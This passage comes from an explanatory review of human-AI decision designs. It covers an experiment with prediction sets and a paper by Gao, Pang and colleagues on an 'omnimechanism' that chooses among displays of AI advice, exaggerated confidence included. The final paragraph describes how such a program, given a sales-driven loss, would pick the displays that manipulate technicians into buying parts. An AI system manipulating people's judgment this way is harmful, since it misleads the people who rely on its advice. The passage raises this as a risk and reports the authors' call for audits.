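Noorani and colleagues tested the effect on decisions with 50 online participants, who each completed 20 trials. Participants saw an image for one second and estimated how many triangles, squares or stars it contained by naming three consecutive numbers. The AI, a Gemini model, saw a version of the image with heavy visual noise. After seeing the AI's set, participants viewed the image again for half a second and revised their range. They then saw the AI's updated set and had to give a final range of exactly three numbers.

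The researchers assigned each participant to one of three versions of the algorithm.

| Version | Harm target | Complementarity target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The error rates of the sets settled near these targets, and the participants' answers varied with the sets. In version A, participants who started with the correct number in their range abandoned it in 5.1% of trials without a harm error and 35.3% of trials with one. In version B, participants who started without the correct number found it in 35.8% of trials where the AI supplied it and 6.4% of trials where the AI did not.

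These gaps probably overstate the influence of the sets, because the AI is more likely to omit the correct answer on hard images, where people may also be more likely to change a correct answer. Image difficulty is less likely to distort the comparison between versions, since the assignment did not depend on the images. Participants abandoned correct answers more often with version B than with version A, and corrected wrong answers more often with version A than with version C. These differences are uncertain because each version had only about 17 people.

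Even if the sets fully explained the percentages in version A, the harm target would limit the damage but not eliminate it. When the AI drops the truth in 5% of the trials where a person starts with it, the person abandons it in about 6.6% of those trials. When the AI drops it in 30%, the person abandons it in about 14%. No group worked without an AI or saw its probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether the sets were better than either alternative.

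A larger test on synthetic patient records gave similar results, but a language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the physician. Its prompt said that the AI had clinical evidence the physician could not see, and included the instruction "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer". The simulated physician's willingness to follow the sets was therefore partly a result of the prompt.

### Learning how people respond

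In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) let a program decide how to use advice. For each case, the program decides whether to ask a person. If it does, it also chooses what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It might show the forecast, hide it, or display inflated confidence. The total loss is the error of the final answer, plus a penalty $c$ if the program asked someone.

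The program relies on a model that predicts, for each kind of case and each option, the joint distribution of the final answer and the truth. Suppose that in some kind of case the predicted error is 0.20 for the AI alone, 0.15 for a person who sees the plain forecast and 0.12 for one who sees an exaggerated forecast. If consulting a person adds a penalty of 0.05, the exaggerated display has the lowest total, 0.17. If the penalty is 0.10, the AI alone is best. The same predictions apply in both situations, so the model does not need retraining when the penalty or the measure of error changes, which is what the prefix "omni" refers to.

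The predictions do not have to be right about every person or case. Gao and colleagues require a condition they call collaborative outcome indistinguishability, which has two parts. For every loss and cost under consideration, the predicted average loss must be within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the real one

- for every policy in a chosen comparison class, and
- for the policy that the program itself derives from the predictions.

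The requirement about the program's own policy serves the same purpose as decision calibration does for a best responder. A program that picks the option with the lowest predicted loss tends to pick options whose loss the model underestimates, so the predictions have to be accurate for the options it picks.

The program chooses among its options by the same formula as a quantal responder, with predicted loss in place of utility. This smooths its choices, which makes the condition easier to check. If there are $|A|$ options and the precision is $\lambda$, the program's real average loss exceeds that of the best policy in the comparison class by at most

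$$2\kappa + \frac{\ln |A|}{\lambda}.$$

The program's real loss is at most $\kappa$ above its predicted loss. Its predicted loss is at most $\ln|A|/\lambda$ above that of any other policy, by the calculation that bounded a noisy person's response loss. The predicted loss of each policy in the comparison class is at most $\kappa$ above its real loss. The program's real loss is therefore at most $2\kappa + \ln|A|/\lambda$ above that of any policy in the class. With nine options, $\lambda = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this bound is 0.042.

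The best-response assumption therefore now applies to the program instead of the person. This is an improvement because a designer can make a program follow its predictions closely but cannot make a doctor do so. For a given display and kind of case, the person's answers only need to have the same distribution as in the data.

### The data this takes

To build the model, an algorithm starts with uniform predictions and repeatedly audits them against records of past decisions. If the audit finds a policy whose predicted and real losses differ too much, the algorithm shifts the predictions to reduce the gap and audits them again with fresh data.

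An audit can assess an option only if the records contain it. Gao and colleagues assume that the data collector used every option with probability at least $\gamma$ in every kind of case. The number of records sufficient for one audit then grows like $1/(\gamma^2\kappa^2)$, multiplied by further factors for the complexity of the policies. With nine options in equal use and $\kappa = 0.01$, $1/(\gamma^2\kappa^2)$ is 810,000. If one option appears in only 1% of cases, it is 100 million. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a factor of $1/(\gamma\kappa^2)$, which is 90,000 with equal use and one million with the rare option.

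The assumption requires a hospital to have sometimes hidden or exaggerated the forecast for every kind of patient, including the most seriously ill, and to have collected enough records of these cases before doctors' habits changed. The guarantee does not cover responses that change over time, as people's confidence did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Tests with simulated and recorded people

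Gao and colleagues compared their policies with the best fixed policy, which applies the same rule to every case. The table shows results for a neural network version when asking a person costs nothing. Lower is better for the house prices.

| Task | Human responses | Best fixed policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting, accuracy | Simulated | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Sarcasm, accuracy | Simulated | 79.2% | 80.6% |
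| Cloudy areas in the lungs, score | Recorded | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Heart and central chest, score | Recorded | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| House prices, average error | Partly simulated | 13.4% | 10.5% |

The painting and sarcasm tasks used a simulator fitted to the experiments of Vodrahalli and colleagues. On paintings, no method beat the AI alone by more than 0.1 percentage points. On sarcasm, the learned policy consulted the person again in only 10% of cases. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, its accuracy minus the penalty was 0.792, compared with 0.776 for the best fixed policy. With a penalty of 0.2, the advantage nearly vanished.

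Only the chest X-ray test used recorded responses throughout, from 159 of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. For each case, the program could use the AI's probability, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who saw the AI's probability. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the final probability and the diagnosis. For the heart and central chest, the AI alone matched the learned policy's score of 0.768, so the learned policy beat the best fixed policy only because the fixed policy had to treat both findings alike. The gain for cloudy areas in the lungs is better evidence that choosing case by case helps, but the test set contained only 65 X-rays.

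In the house price task, 437 people estimated prices before and after seeing advice, and a simulator generated the revised estimates for other forms of advice. The learned policy asked for a revision in only 2.8% of cases. When the penalty for asking was high enough that the policy never asked, its average error was still 10.6%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from choosing between the person's initial estimate and two AI predictions, rather than from predicting how people would react to advice.

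These tests show that a program can adapt to different costs without retraining. They give little evidence that it can improve how advice is presented to real people, because the one test that used only recorded responses varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probability, not how it was displayed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the accuracy of the simulators and that the data contain few examples of some options. The theoretical guarantee applies to the neural network only if its predictions satisfy the indistinguishability condition.

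### What each design asks of people and designers

| | Multi-round sets | Forced choice from a set | Narrowed actions | Omnimechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on responses | None in advance, but the truth after each case | Choices with known answers, to tune coverage | Results of whole games at several settings | Results of every option in every kind of case |
| Stable behaviour | Not needed for the sets' error rates | Needed for tuning | Needed for tuning | Needed |
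| What the designer must list | Possible answers | Possible answers | Possible actions, with an AI score for each | Displays and rules for combining answers |
| Can the person overrule the AI? | Yes | Only within the set | Only within the allowed actions | Only if the program asks and its rule gives their answer enough weight |
| What the theory covers | Error rates of the AI's sets | Finding a nearly optimal coverage rate | Finding a nearly optimal level of freedom | Average loss close to that of the best policy in a class |

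The multi-round sets leave the person free to overrule the AI and don't require stable behaviour, so they guarantee nothing about the decision. The other designs can offer stronger guarantees about results because they restrict the person's choice or process the answer afterwards. Intervening in this way is easier to justify when the AI is clearly better than most users, as in the wildfire game, than when the person has evidence the AI lacks. For example, a technician who hears a grinding noise could use that evidence in a multi-round exchange, but it would make no difference on a strict interface that has already ruled out "failure".

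The omnimechanism could take the noise into account through the technician's answer, if past data show that such answers are informative. But the company in the previous section needed the same kind of data, a record of how people react to every display, to find out when a technician would replace a part. The method minimizes whatever loss its operator supplies, so if that loss measures the company's missed sales instead of the technician's costs, the program will pick the displays that sell the most parts. Gao and colleagues warn that their framework could be used to manipulate people's judgment, and they call for transparency and audits. Their design makes one such check fairly simple, because the loss and the cost of asking are separate inputs that an auditor can ask to see.
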